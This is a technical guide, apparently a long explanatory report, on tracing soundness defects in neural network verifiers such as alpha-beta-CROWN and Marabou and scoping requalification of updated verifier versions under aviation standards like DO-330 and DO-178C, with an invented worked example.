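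In 2026, Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui published another way to detect unsoundness, and ACT, a verifier from Sui's university, uses it. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the results lie within the bounds the verifier computed. The false upper bound of 0 for the toy network g would fail this check on the input 1, because g(1) is 1. The check doesn't require a counterexample to the property, so it can expose a wrong bound even if the property holds.

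A company that stored the bounds from its original runs could apply the same check to old proofs, but passing it would be weak evidence. *SoundnessBench* reports that in two networks, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input. Random samples would rarely land on errors that small.

### Tracing the verdicts that a defect affects

Suppose a company froze the 2024 competition version of α,β-CROWN and had submitted 400 "holds" verdicts when it learned of the average-pooling defect. It could trace the effect in five steps:

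1. Confirm that the frozen commit contains the defect, by reading the code and running the developers' test case.
2. Describe the affected feature precisely enough for a script to find it. Here the script looks for average-pooling layers whose stride differs from the kernel size.
3. List every "holds" verdict that depended on the feature.
4. Rerun those questions on a corrected version, or replace the verdicts with other evidence.
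5. Open a problem report for whatever remains.

The second step is easy to get wrong. ONNX files record both the kernel size and the stride, but if a file gives no stride, the ONNX default is 1, whereas PyTorch's default is the kernel size. A script that used PyTorch's default would miss the layers it was supposed to find.

The list in the third step can leave out inconclusive verdicts, which never counted as evidence, and "violated" verdicts whose counterexamples still work. The ACAS Xu networks have no pooling layers, so this defect doesn't affect proofs about them.

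Suppose 24 verdicts remain, and on the corrected version 20 properties hold again, one is violated and three are inconclusive. The company can replace the 20 old proofs if it has qualified the corrected version. The violated property is now a problem with the product, and an engineer has to decide whether the aircraft is less safe. The three inconclusive properties have no proof. Their old verdicts may well be right, but the company can't keep citing them, so it needs longer runs, tests or a limit on how the product operates.

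Other defects affect far more evidence. A company that checks image classifiers might find that the "or" bug puts nearly every verdict on its list, because ordinary robustness properties contain an "or".

Marabou's defect is worse because nobody knows its cause. Marabou's developers suspected the interaction with a part of the Gurobi solver that handles quadratic problems. A company with the 2023 version therefore couldn't write the script for the second step, and would have to doubt at least every verdict that used Gurobi. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the Tanh networks, but nobody can show that an unknown cause is gone. That version also doesn't support vision transformers, so it can't rerun those questions.

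### Choosing a remedy for a soundness defect

Restricting the verifier's use is enough if the company understands the cause and doesn't need the affected feature. For example, it could add a check to the launch script that rejects networks using average pooling with unequal stride and kernel size. A memo would be less reliable, since the next engineer may not read it.

If the company does need the feature, a backport is usually the best remedy for a small, well-understood fix. The correction to auto_LiRPA concerns one type of layer, and a reviewer can compare the code before and after. But nobody else will run the company's version, so nobody else will find mistakes in the backport.

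The company should test a backport on questions with known answers of both kinds. *SoundnessBench* supplies properties that are violated. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* supplies a program that generates properties that hold by construction. One of its designs passes each input x through

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

before the rest of the network. As long as x stays between a and b, both ReLUs are zero and the result is always t. The rest of the network then receives the same values every time and gives the same answer, however large it is. A verifier that reports a violation there is wrong. The company could put an average-pooling layer in the later part of the network to exercise the code it changed.

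Adopting the new release means analysing every other change made since the freeze. The extra analysis makes sense if the company needs several fixes, if the correction depends on other new code, or if a new programme is about to start and will need a qualification anyway.

Running both versions side by side helps find further defects. If one version reports "holds" and the other "violated", running the counterexample through the network shows which is faulty. The method in *DelBugV* (2023) can then shrink the network while keeping the error, giving the developers a much smaller case to debug.

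The company should decide in advance how to treat counterexamples that meet the output conditions only within a numerical tolerance. In VNN-COMP 2026, a counterexample that needed a tolerance of 0.0001 earned points for the team that found it, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. Only a counterexample that violated the property exactly in the organisers' reference run could do that. This rule is fair in a competition, but the company should open a problem report in both cases, because a near miss of that size may matter for its product.

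Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence that a result is correct when they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same average-pooling defect because both used auto_LiRPA, so each would have confirmed the other's false proofs.

A very different kind of tool may avoid the shared bug but introduce its own errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven verifiers for ordinary software on 912 questions about neural network code. Three percent of all runs gave a wrong verdict, but most runs were inconclusive, and 22 percent of those that reached an answer were wrong. Nearly all the wrong verdicts were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, gave ten false proofs.

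### Open problem reports

AC 20-189 is the FAA's circular on open problem reports, and AMC 20-189 is EASA's counterpart. They concern the systems, software and electronic hardware in a product, and sort the problem reports still open at approval into four classes:

- **significant**: the problem could contribute to a serious failure condition
- **functional**: it could affect a function, but not that seriously
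- **process**: the company departed from its process, with no possible effect on safety or function
- **life cycle data**: a document or record is deficient

A verifier stays on the ground, so the company treats a defect in it as a known problem of the tool under DO-330, not as a problem in the product itself. But if the defect undermines a proof about the airborne network, the company has to open a report on the product's evidence, and that report falls under the circular.

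Until the company has other evidence to replace the lost proofs, it should classify the report for each of the three inconclusive questions by the worst effect that a violation of the property could have. The report on the property about a close, head-on intruder would then be "significant". The "process" class does not fit, even though the fault was in a tool, because it requires the company to rule out any effect on safety or function, which it can no longer do.

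A verifier defect that a company leaves unresolved on one aircraft could also delay a later aircraft that reuses the software. Before a company reuses software approved under an older edition of DO-178, the FAA expects it to review the open problem reports and plan how to resolve any with a potential safety impact on the new installation. The company must also correct process deficiencies that left an objective unmet, and the FAA may ask for evidence that it closed the reports. A false proof that the company used to meet an objective would probably count as such a deficiency.

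### A retrained network that the old version cannot handle

Retraining often changes only a network's parameters. The company then has to repeat its proofs, but it can still use the old verifier. The old version becomes a problem when the new network contains a type of layer it doesn't support. Bright, for example, currently handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations.

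The average-pooling defect shows that a verifier can accept a layer it can't handle. The company should therefore keep a list of the layers it has tested, including their settings, and check each retrained network against that list before running the verifier.

Restricting the network instead of changing the verifier is often the cheapest remedy. If the training team can get nearly the same performance with ReLU as with a newer layer type, the company avoids a requalification. Backporting support for a new layer is a poor choice because it requires new bounding code.

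If the company needs the new layer, it can use the new release for the new network and keep the old version for products already in service. Each verdict then depends on only one version, but the company must maintain two tools. Before dropping the old version, it should check that the new release still handles all the old networks, since a new release can drop support, as Marabou did for vision transformers between 2023 and 2024.

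### Hardware or licences that the company can no longer get

Restricting how the fixed version of the verifier is used doesn't help when the last suitable graphics processor fails or a solver licence expires. Porting that version to new libraries may change most of its arithmetic code, so it can take as much analysis as a new release.

The company should compare the old and new versions of the verifier while the old one still runs, so it should start the comparison when it uses its last spare machine or when a vendor announces the end of a licence.

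Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact mathematical output and still fail to bound what the deployed network computes with rounding. Replacing the aircraft's onboard computer can therefore weaken an old proof even if the verifier hasn't changed.

### A newer verifier that settles inconclusive cases

This event puts no existing evidence at risk, so the company may decide to do nothing. Before updating, it should try running the old version for longer. According to MathWorks, β-CROWN is complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, although it can need significant memory and running time. A question about such a network that was inconclusive after 116 seconds might be resolved after a day. This guarantee does not extend to Tanh networks.

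If that fails, the company can run the new verifier beside the old one without qualifying it first. Counterexamples are easy to check, but the company can't use a "holds" verdict as evidence until it has qualified the new version or checked a proof certificate.

Newly settled cases also deserve extra suspicion, since Marabou's unsound proofs about vision transformers would have looked like exactly this kind of progress.

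A newer verifier might also find a violation in a product that is already flying. A manager may therefore prefer not to run it, but an assessor is unlikely to accept that reason.

### The case for freezing and the case for updating

The strongest argument for freezing is that the company knows how its verifier behaves. Engineers have learned its limits, and they can repeat an old proof and get the same answer. But a rerun will also reproduce a false proof, and the company will learn of a frozen version's defects only if somebody keeps looking for them. The 2024 competition version of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the next two competitions, had the average-pooling defect, which was discovered only because researchers built a test for it.

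Supporters of updating reply that an old version accumulates known defects, including some in its libraries. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) reports 26 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 18 of which the developers had confirmed. One made a function return NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". This could be dangerous in a verifier. Every less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that reports "holds" whenever it finds no bound below zero would treat NaN as a success.

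That NaN bug was also the only one of the 26 that the developers had fixed when the paper appeared, so updating the libraries would have left the other 25 in place. A new release can also add bugs, and it may not deal with rounding. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports unsound results from rounding in several leading verifiers and proposes a GPU-based solver, JET, that accounts for rounding.

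Loss of expertise is a better argument for updating. When the people who understand an old version leave, nobody may be able to judge whether a new defect report applies to it. A company can train its own engineers to maintain the old code, but it has to keep doing so for decades, and few engineers want to spend their careers on an old verifier.

Freezing the verifier version is the better default for evidence the company has already submitted, because an update creates a lot of work and may not make any existing proof more trustworthy. This is true only if a named engineer follows the defect reports for the verifier and its libraries, and reruns the soundness tests when new defects are reported. A company that can't assign an engineer to this should plan regular updates, for instance at the start of each new programme, and pay for the requalification. Freezing a version and then ignoring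 it is the worst choice, because the company gives up the fixes without learning that it needs them.

| Event | Stay and restrict | Backport one fix | Adopt the new release | Run both | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness defect, known cause, feature not used | Enough, if a script enforces it | Optional | Unnecessary | Optional | Restrict |
| Soundness defect, known cause, feature used | Leaves affected proofs without support | Good for a small fix | Good if several fixes are due | Useful for finding other errors | Backport, then rerun affected proofs |
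| Soundness defect, unknown cause | Unsafe, because nobody knows what to restrict | Impossible | Doesn't show that the cause is gone | Useful if the second tool shares no key libraries | Replace doubtful proofs using a different verifier or other evidence |
| Retrained network with an unsupported layer | Good if the team can avoid the layer | Risky, because it needs new bounding code | Good after checking support for old networks | Good for keeping products separate | Avoid the layer, or use the new release for the new network only |
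| Hardware or licence no longer available | Works only while spares last | Often as much work as an update | Usually necessary in the end | Essential while the old machine works | Run both, then move |
| Newer verifier settles inconclusive cases | Acceptable; try longer runs first | Rarely worthwhile | Worthwhile if the new proofs are needed as evidence | Good for finding violations | Run both, and qualify the new version only if its proofs are needed |

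## Scoping requalification after an update, step by step

Once a company decides to move to a new verifier version, it must decide which qualification work to repeat. If it repeats too little, it may rely on a false proof, but if it has to repeat everything for every update, it will soon stop updating. An article in Tech Briefs from the Open-DO initiative, which promotes more continuous certification, calls this the "big freeze". The evidence behind safety-critical software can be ten times as large as the software, and a change often means regenerating all of it, so companies avoid changes.

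DO-330 requires an impact analysis when a tool changes but leaves the method to the company, and no standard describes a method for neural network verifiers. The eight steps below are therefore a proposal. Most build on an existing rule, and the last column shows the parts that no standard prescribes.

| Step | Existing rule behind it | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the permitted use | Tool operational requirements (DO-330); tool plan (ISO 26262-8) | A list of the layer types and forms of property in use |
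| 2. List every difference between the baselines | Traceable baselines (DO-178C); identification of changes (IEC 61508-3) | Indirect dependencies and default settings |
| 3. Assign each difference to a class | None | The whole step |
| 4. Trace each difference to tool requirements and past verdicts | Impact analysis (DO-330) | The search through past verdicts |
| 5. Choose the tests | Re-verification after a change (DO-330) | Minimum work for each class |
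| 6. Run both versions on the same cases | None | The whole step |
| 7. Explain every disagreement | Problem reports (DO-178C) | What each kind of disagreement can mean |
| 8. Update the records and known limitations | Index of tools (DO-178C); analysis of known problems (DO-330) | A version label on every verdict |

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the steps fit together. A company has qualified a verifier at TQL-5 and archived 3,000 verdicts from it: 2,400 "holds", 420 "violated" and 180 "inconclusive". All the company's networks use ReLU. The new release has a new branching rule, which chooses the neuron to split next, and needs a newer version of PyTorch.

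### Steps 1 and 2: the permitted use and the list of differences

The company starts with the verifier's permitted use because that use determines how much of the update matters. In the example, the verifier must handle fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, a range for each input, and output conditions that may contain "or". If the new release also supports transformers, the company can leave transformer support out of its requirements and make the launch script reject such networks.

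If the company also wants to widen the verifier's permitted use, for instance because the training team would like a new layer type, it should qualify that change separately from the update. If it does both at once, engineers will struggle to tell whether a surprising verdict comes from the new version or from the new kind of network.

The engineers list the differences by comparing the two manifests line by line and then comparing the code. Release notes aren't enough, because developers write them for people interested in new features. In the example, the notes mention the branching rule and PyTorch. The comparison also turns up new CUDA libraries that came with PyTorch, a reworded error message, and a larger default batch size, which is the number of cases the GPU handles at once. Changing the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

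### Step 3: from the class of change to the minimum work

Each difference goes into one of eight classes:

| Class of change | Example | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| Text and records | A reworded error message | Confirm that no other program reads the text; rerun the reference questions |
| Unused function | Support for transformers | Block it in the launch script and test the block |
| Pure heuristic | A new branching rule | Read the code to confirm that it can't drop a case or alter a bound; run questions with known answers; compare both versions on every past question that needed splitting |
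| Settings and defaults | A larger batch size | Print every value in both versions; restore the old value, or treat the difference as a change to whatever the setting controls |
| Parser or converter | A switch to VNN-LIB 2.0 | Compare what both versions read from every archived file; test each form of property in use |
| Bounding code or case bookkeeping | A new clipping method | Have someone other than the developer review the code; repeat the tests for every affected layer; compare both versions on every past question that used it |
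| Arithmetic | A new PyTorch, solver, driver or GPU | Repeat all qualification tests; compare bounds as well as verdicts on every past question |
| Core | A rewrite | Full requalification |

A difference that fits two classes gets the more demanding treatment. If a change that developers describe as a branching rule also discards cases it treats as settled, it belongs with the case bookkeeping. In the example, an engineer reads the new rule and finds that it only returns the number of a neuron. Unchanged code creates both cases from that number, so the rule is a pure heuristic.

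### Steps 4 and 5: tracing the differences and choosing the tests

For each difference, the engineers ask which tool requirement could now fail and which past verdicts depended on the old behaviour. Suppose the logs show that the verifier split neurons for 1,100 of the 3,000 questions and settled or abandoned the others without splitting. The change to the branching rule can affect only those 1,100. PyTorch did the arithmetic for all 3,000, so the change to the library puts all of them in scope, even though the developers would probably call the branching rule the main change.

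Verdicts from the old version remain valid evidence if that version was sound. An update casts doubt on them only if it reveals a defect in that version, for instance by fixing one. The company therefore has to decide separately whether it can trust the new version and whether it can still trust the old verdicts.

At TQL-5, the company owns the qualification tests and can run them unattended. Running them all usually takes less effort than debating which ones to skip. Engineers' judgement is more useful for choosing extra tests. For example, two VNN-COMP benchmarks are well suited to testing a new branching rule.

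One such benchmark is SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester. As Ladner and colleagues describe, it starts from 100 logical formulas, 50 of which are satisfiable, meaning that some combination of true and false values makes them true. A program turns each formula into a ReLU network. One half of the network computes the formula, and the other rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the right verdict is known in advance for all 100. If the verifier returns "holds" for any of the 50 satisfiable formulas, it has produced a false proof.

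The other benchmark comes from Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It makes neurons that were always on or always off over the input region switch between the two, which forces the verifier to split more often. Since the correct verdict stays the same, the company could run its own networks through the program and check that no verdict flips between "holds" and "violated".

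### Step 6: running both versions on the same cases

The engineers should rerun the old version rather than rely only on the archived verdicts, because the machine may have changed since those were recorded. Running the old version twice also helps. If six verdicts near the time limit flip between two identical runs, six such flips with the new version are no reason for concern.

Both versions need the same time limits and random seeds, and one unchanged program must check their counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's counterexample check in 2026, so NeuralSAT could get a different result than in 2025 on the same question, with no change to its code.

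Two versions of a verifier can return the same verdict even though their arithmetic differs. If a proof needs a lower bound above zero, then bounds of 0.31 and 0.02 both give "holds". The company should therefore save the first bound that each version computes, before any splitting, and use the same slopes α in both runs so that heuristics don't affect the comparison. If the two bounds differ by much more than rounding can explain, something else in the calculation has changed.

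All this takes fairly little machine time. The time limits for the 3,618 questions in VNN-COMP 2026 totaled 147.5 hours, or about 147 seconds per question. With the same average limit, running 3,000 questions on two versions would take at most 245 hours, about ten days on one machine or one day on ten.

Engineers' time is scarcer than computing time, and renting more computers doesn't shorten the work of explaining why the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 89 questions and an engineer needs four hours on average to explain each one, the work takes 356 hours, or almost nine working weeks.

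### Step 7: explaining every disagreement

In the example, both versions give the same verdict on 2,911 questions. The 89 disagreements fall into these groups:

| Old verdict | New verdict | Cases | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Inconclusive | 31 | The new version is slower on this question, or the old bound was wrongly tight |
| Inconclusive | Holds | 46 | The new version is better, or it has produced a false proof |
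| Inconclusive | Violated | 5 | The product breaks a property that nobody had settled |
| Violated | Inconclusive | 4 | The new search misses a violation that the old one found |
| Holds | Violated | 3 | The old proof is false, or the new counterexample is invalid |
| Violated | Holds | 0 | The new proof is false, if the stored counterexample is still valid |

The update changed two things at once, so the engineers first test each change separately. They run the 89 questions with the new rule on the old PyTorch, then with the old rule on the new PyTorch. These 178 runs take at most about seven hours. If the new code won't run on the old PyTorch, they can usually put the old rule into the new version.

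All 31 properties that went from "holds" to "inconclusive" hold again with the old rule on the new PyTorch, so the new rule is just slower on them and the old proofs stand. This had to be checked because a false proof can also become "inconclusive" after an update. When developers fix an unsound bound, the corrected bound may be too loose to prove anything, and the result then looks the same as a slow run.

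A change from "inconclusive" to "holds" puts no existing evidence at risk, because nobody relied on the old verdict. The company needs to explain the change only if it wants to use the new proof. To do so, it can rerun the old version on the same 46 questions with ten times the time limit, which takes at most 19 hours. If the old version then proves 40 of them, the new rule probably just finds the same proofs faster, although a bug in code that both versions share would make both wrong. The company shouldn't use the new proofs of the other six as evidence until it has confirmed them another way.

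The engineers first examine the three results that changed from "holds" to "violated". Two of the counterexamples break their properties only if the company allows a tolerance of 0.0001, so the engineers record both properties as borderline and open problem reports. The third breaks its property even with no tolerance, so the old proof was false.

When the engineers put the old branching rule into the new version, the false proof comes back, so the update has not fixed the bug. The defect is in the bounding code, which is the same in both versions, and the new rule only happened to lead the search to the counterexample. The splitting rule affected the average-pooling defect in a similar way. The company has to stop the update until someone corrects the bounding code, and trace the defect through its old verdicts.

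When the cause of a disagreement is unclear, the engineers can search the repository's history. They test the version halfway between the old and new ones, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change in verdict, and repeat until they find the commit responsible. With 500 commits in between, this takes about nine builds.

The comparison program should record a missing counterexample separately from a wrong verdict. The 2026 competition results count both under one heading, with 955 cases for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. A reader can't tell from the totals alone how many were false proofs and how many were badly written output files.

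### What 3,000 clean results prove

Suppose the developers correct the defect, the company runs all 3,000 questions again, and nobody finds a false proof. It is tempting to turn this into a number. If a verifier gives a false proof on a fraction p of all questions, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95 percent confidence, then, the error rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 questions, that is 0.1 percent.

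Even if the calculation were valid, an error rate of 0.1 percent would still allow three false proofs in 3,000 questions. The calculation also depends on two conditions that the company can't meet.

The bound requires the questions to be independent. The company's 3,000 questions cover a limited number of networks, and many of the properties are nearly identical. Bugs tend to affect all the questions in a similar group or none of them. The average-pooling defect, for example, showed up on networks with one input channel but not on similar networks with three. If the 3,000 questions fall into 30 groups, and the questions within each group pass or fail together, n is effectively 30 and the bound is about 10 percent.

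The archived questions also have to represent those the company will ask next. They are about old networks, and the old version settled 94 percent of them. The company is updating partly to settle harder questions about newer networks, and the archive has few examples of those.

The formula is also valid only if someone would notice a false proof, but nobody knows the right answer to most of the 3,000 questions. The company can observe only that no counterexample has turned up. *SoundnessBench* and SAT ReLU have known answers, but they are small. A clean run on the 206 hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* would give a bound of 1.5 percent, and one on the 50 satisfiable formulas in SAT ReLU would give 6 percent.

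So the company shouldn't put "error rate below 0.1 percent" in its safety evidence. The comparison is worth running because it finds bugs, as it did in the example, but it can't replace a review of the code that the proofs depend on.

### Step 8: records and known limitations

The company enters the new baseline in its index of tools and files the list of differences, the test results and the explanation of each disagreement. In the example, the known limitations include the two borderline properties, the six unconfirmed proofs and the 31 questions for which the new version needs a longer time limit.

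Each verdict needs a label with the version that produced it. After the update, the 31 properties still depend on the old version unless the company gives the new one more time and proves them again. Without labels, somebody will assume in ten years that all the evidence came from the newest baseline, and may delete the old one.

### When the analysis fails

The company should give up on a partial analysis and requalify the verifier in full if any of these is true:

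- The whole update arrived as one huge commit. Engineers can't assign thousands of edited lines to classes if nothing separates one change from another, and searching the history leads them straight back to the same commit.
- The company has no written tool requirements. There is then nothing to trace the differences to, and at TQL-5 it also means that the original qualification was incomplete.
- The developers have rewritten the core, as Vanderbilt's group did when it wrote n2v, a Python successor to NNV. A coding agent can now do this in a couple of months, and the new program may well keep the old name.
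- The old version no longer runs, so the company can't separate the effects of the update from those of a new machine.
- A disagreement between "holds" and "violated" remains unexplained.

Full requalification means treating the new version as a tool the company has never used. At TQL-5, the company can still reuse its requirements and most of its tests. It can also compare the two versions to look for bugs, but it can't cite the old version's record as evidence for the new one.

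A company should also requalify the verifier from scratch if its engineers estimate that the impact analysis will take longer than requalification.

### Keeping heuristics outside the qualified part

Many of the yearly changes to verifiers concern how the search proceeds. If a company could separate the search code from the code the proof depends on, it would need to requalify only when the proof code changed.

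One way to do this is to run the heuristics as a separate program that can only make suggestions, such as splitting neuron 212 or using a slope of 0.4 for neuron 87. The qualified part checks that the slope lies between 0 and 1, creates both halves of the split itself, computes the bounds and keeps the list of open cases. A bad suggestion then wastes time but can't cause a false proof.

DO-330 calls this kind of isolation "protection". According to Pothon, it lets a company qualify only some functions of a tool, or qualify them at different levels. The company has to describe the mechanism in the tool's architecture and verify that it works. Techniques include separating functions in memory and time, and deactivating unneeded functions.

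DO-330's guidance on separating functions with different qualification levels fits verifiers imperfectly. It requires that the less qualified function have no effect on the output of the more qualified one, but a bad branching rule can turn "holds" into "inconclusive". The company would have to persuade its assessor that this is acceptable because the change is always to a more cautious result. The guidance also applies only if the tool contains a function above TQL-5. Most companies will qualify their verifier at TQL-5, where separating the heuristics makes the impact analysis easier but doesn't formally reduce the work required.

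The leading verifiers are also not built this way. α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes by gradient ascent while it computes the bounds, and it includes the split constraints in the same calculation, which is a large part of why it is fast. Someone would have to separate these steps in the code and keep them separate through every later release, and the modified verifier would probably settle fewer questions within the time limit.

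The separation would not have helped with the new PyTorch version either, because PyTorch does the arithmetic in the part that stays qualified. The example's defective bounding code would also have stayed where it was.

### Having a small checker confirm the proofs

A company can avoid much of this work if a small qualified checker confirms the verifier's proof certificates, because the company can then replace the verifier whenever it likes.

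*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced *proof production* for neural network verifiers that use case splitting, adding it to Marabou. For each final case, Marabou's certificate contains a list of numbers. The checker uses them to combine the network's equations and limits into a contradiction, which shows that the case contains no violation. The checker only adds and multiplies, and avoiding division makes it less sensitive to rounding. If a rounding error has led the verifier to a false proof, the combination produces no contradiction and the user gets a warning.

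*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) presents a checker that works with several verifiers. Its certificate is simpler because it records only which neurons the verifier assumed to be on or off in each final case, and the checker works out the rest.

The toy network from the beginning, g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, shows how this works. To prove that g stays below 1.5, a verifier could split on the first neuron, since the output can't exceed 1 in either case. The certificate lists only "neuron 1 off" and "neuron 1 on". The checker confirms that the tree contains both branches of every split. It then uses a solver to check whether any input in either case gives an output of 1.5 or more, and accepts the proof if none does.

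The checker has about 800 lines of code, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have about 20,000 each. An assessor could read all of it in a few days. Duong and colleagues tested it on 400 properties of 16 networks, all of which hold. They counted a problem as solved only if verification, writing the certificate and checking it took no more than 1,000 seconds altogether:

| | Fully connected networks (200 problems) | Convolutional networks (200 problems) | Total |
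|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with the new checker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

Duong and colleagues also tested the checker on proofs from two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, and it confirmed between 93.7 and 99.4 percent of them. On 54 problems that Marabou could verify, the slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's. If the invented company got the same rates on its 2,400 "holds" verdicts, between 14 and 151 would remain unconfirmed. It would need the eight-step procedure only for those, or it could give the checker more time.

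The company could also use a new verifier to write certificates for properties that the old version proved years ago. The evidence for those properties would then depend on the checker, so defects in the old verifier would no longer affect it.

Few companies could do this today. The published checker handles fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks but not residual networks, whose connections skip layers. The paper attributes this to missing engineering work, not a flaw in the method. The paper also left out ACAS Xu, because those networks have so few inputs that verifiers can settle the questions without splitting neurons. A certificate that records only neuron splits can't describe a proof that splits the input box, so the format might not fit a company's proofs for a small control network at all.

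The 800 lines don't include the solver, Gurobi. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* assumes that the solver is correct and suggests using several solvers to guard against errors. This dependence is a serious weakness for a company that wants to keep its checker unchanged for decades, because Gurobi is a large commercial program with its own releases, licences and rounding tolerances. Some of the verifiers also use Gurobi, so one error could affect both the proof and the check. The evidence for the checker's own code is also limited, because the paper proves the algorithm correct but checks the code only with a tool that analyses it to a certain depth.

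Marabou's certificates can be checked without a solver, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the checker is part of Marabou itself, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since written a separate version in Imandra, a language in which they can also prove the checker correct. This version is closer to what a certified product needs, although Marabou proves far fewer properties than the leading verifiers.

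Certificates can also get very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Better engineering may never remove this limit, because a method that always gave short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt. Still, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports cutting proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while adding 7 to 20 percent to verification time.

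A company that uses a checker still has to control the rest of the chain, because the checker can confirm a proof about the wrong network if the converter made a mistake, or about the wrong property if someone mixed up the units. But the company would have to control those items without a checker too, and they change less often than the verifier.

More verifiers may come to support certificates. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Such a requirement would give teams a reason to keep certificates working from one year to the next, which at present only their industrial users would want.

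### Requalifying every release automatically

A company could also make requalification take so little work that it no longer matters how often the verifier changes. AdaCore's *Qualification Material Available for GNATcheck and GNATcoverage* (2011) announced a system for this called the Qualifying Machine, which AdaCore described as "first steps". It was meant to maintain a tool and its qualification documents together, so that each version would come with up-to-date evidence. After a new feature or bug fix, AdaCore would requalify only what had changed. The ultimate goal was to automate the most time-consuming work, such as checking that every requirement traces to a test.

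Parts of this idea are now sold as commercial products. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kits for aiT* describes packages for the company's timing analyser that contain the tool requirements and matching test cases, and help customers automate the qualification. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ferreira Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025) presents tools that generate the documents DO-178C requires for each software component and merge them with the earlier ones.

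A server could build every new commit of the neural network verifier, run the reference questions and the known-answer tests, and sort the disagreements into the groups above. The company would learn of a changed verdict within days, while the developer who caused it still remembers why, and wouldn't have to adopt each version. When it decided to update, it would have twelve months of small comparisons.

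In the GE Aviation Systems patent application *Tool Verification System and Method of Verifying an Unqualified Component*, Schwindt (2020) notes that a tool stays qualified only in an unchanged environment, so companies put off even security updates. The proposed system records the calls between the tool and an already qualified component, such as its operating system. When a new version of the component arrives, the system runs the same tests, records the calls again and compares the two sets, including their timing. If they match closely enough, the new component counts as qualified.

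In the example, the verifier would be the qualified tool and PyTorch the updated component. The comparison would detect a switch from the GPU to the CPU, because the calls to the GPU driver would disappear. It would probably miss the most important changes, those in the numerical results, because two versions of PyTorch can receive the same calls in the same order and return slightly different numbers. If the system also compared the numbers, it would flag every harmless rounding difference, and an engineer would have to check each one. The application also doesn't show that any regulator has accepted the method.

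A broader objection to automatic requalification is that the system that decides whether a new version passes is itself a tool, which the company may have to qualify if nobody checks its decisions. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) warns that the burden of qualifying automated tools under DO-330 can cancel out the time they save. The organisation it describes avoids this by using already qualified tools, but nobody sells one that compares neural network verifiers.

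Automation also repeats only existing tests. If a release adds a clipping method, the server will run the old tests on it and may report no failures. Someone still has to notice that the proofs now depend on new code and write a test for it. The authority's approval remains a separate step for each aircraft programme, so a company that qualified a new version every week could not get them all approved.

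AdaCore could plan for continuous requalification because it both develops its tools and writes their qualification documents. A company that uses a research verifier controls only the documents. It can't make a university team split its work into small commits or keep an interface stable.

AdaCore also sells the opposite service, its sustained branches. Its *Technology Annex*, on railway software, explains that a customer who has chosen a compiler version needs a specific justification to switch, even to a corrected version. With a sustained branch, AdaCore describes each fix in detail, and the justification has to cover only those fixes.
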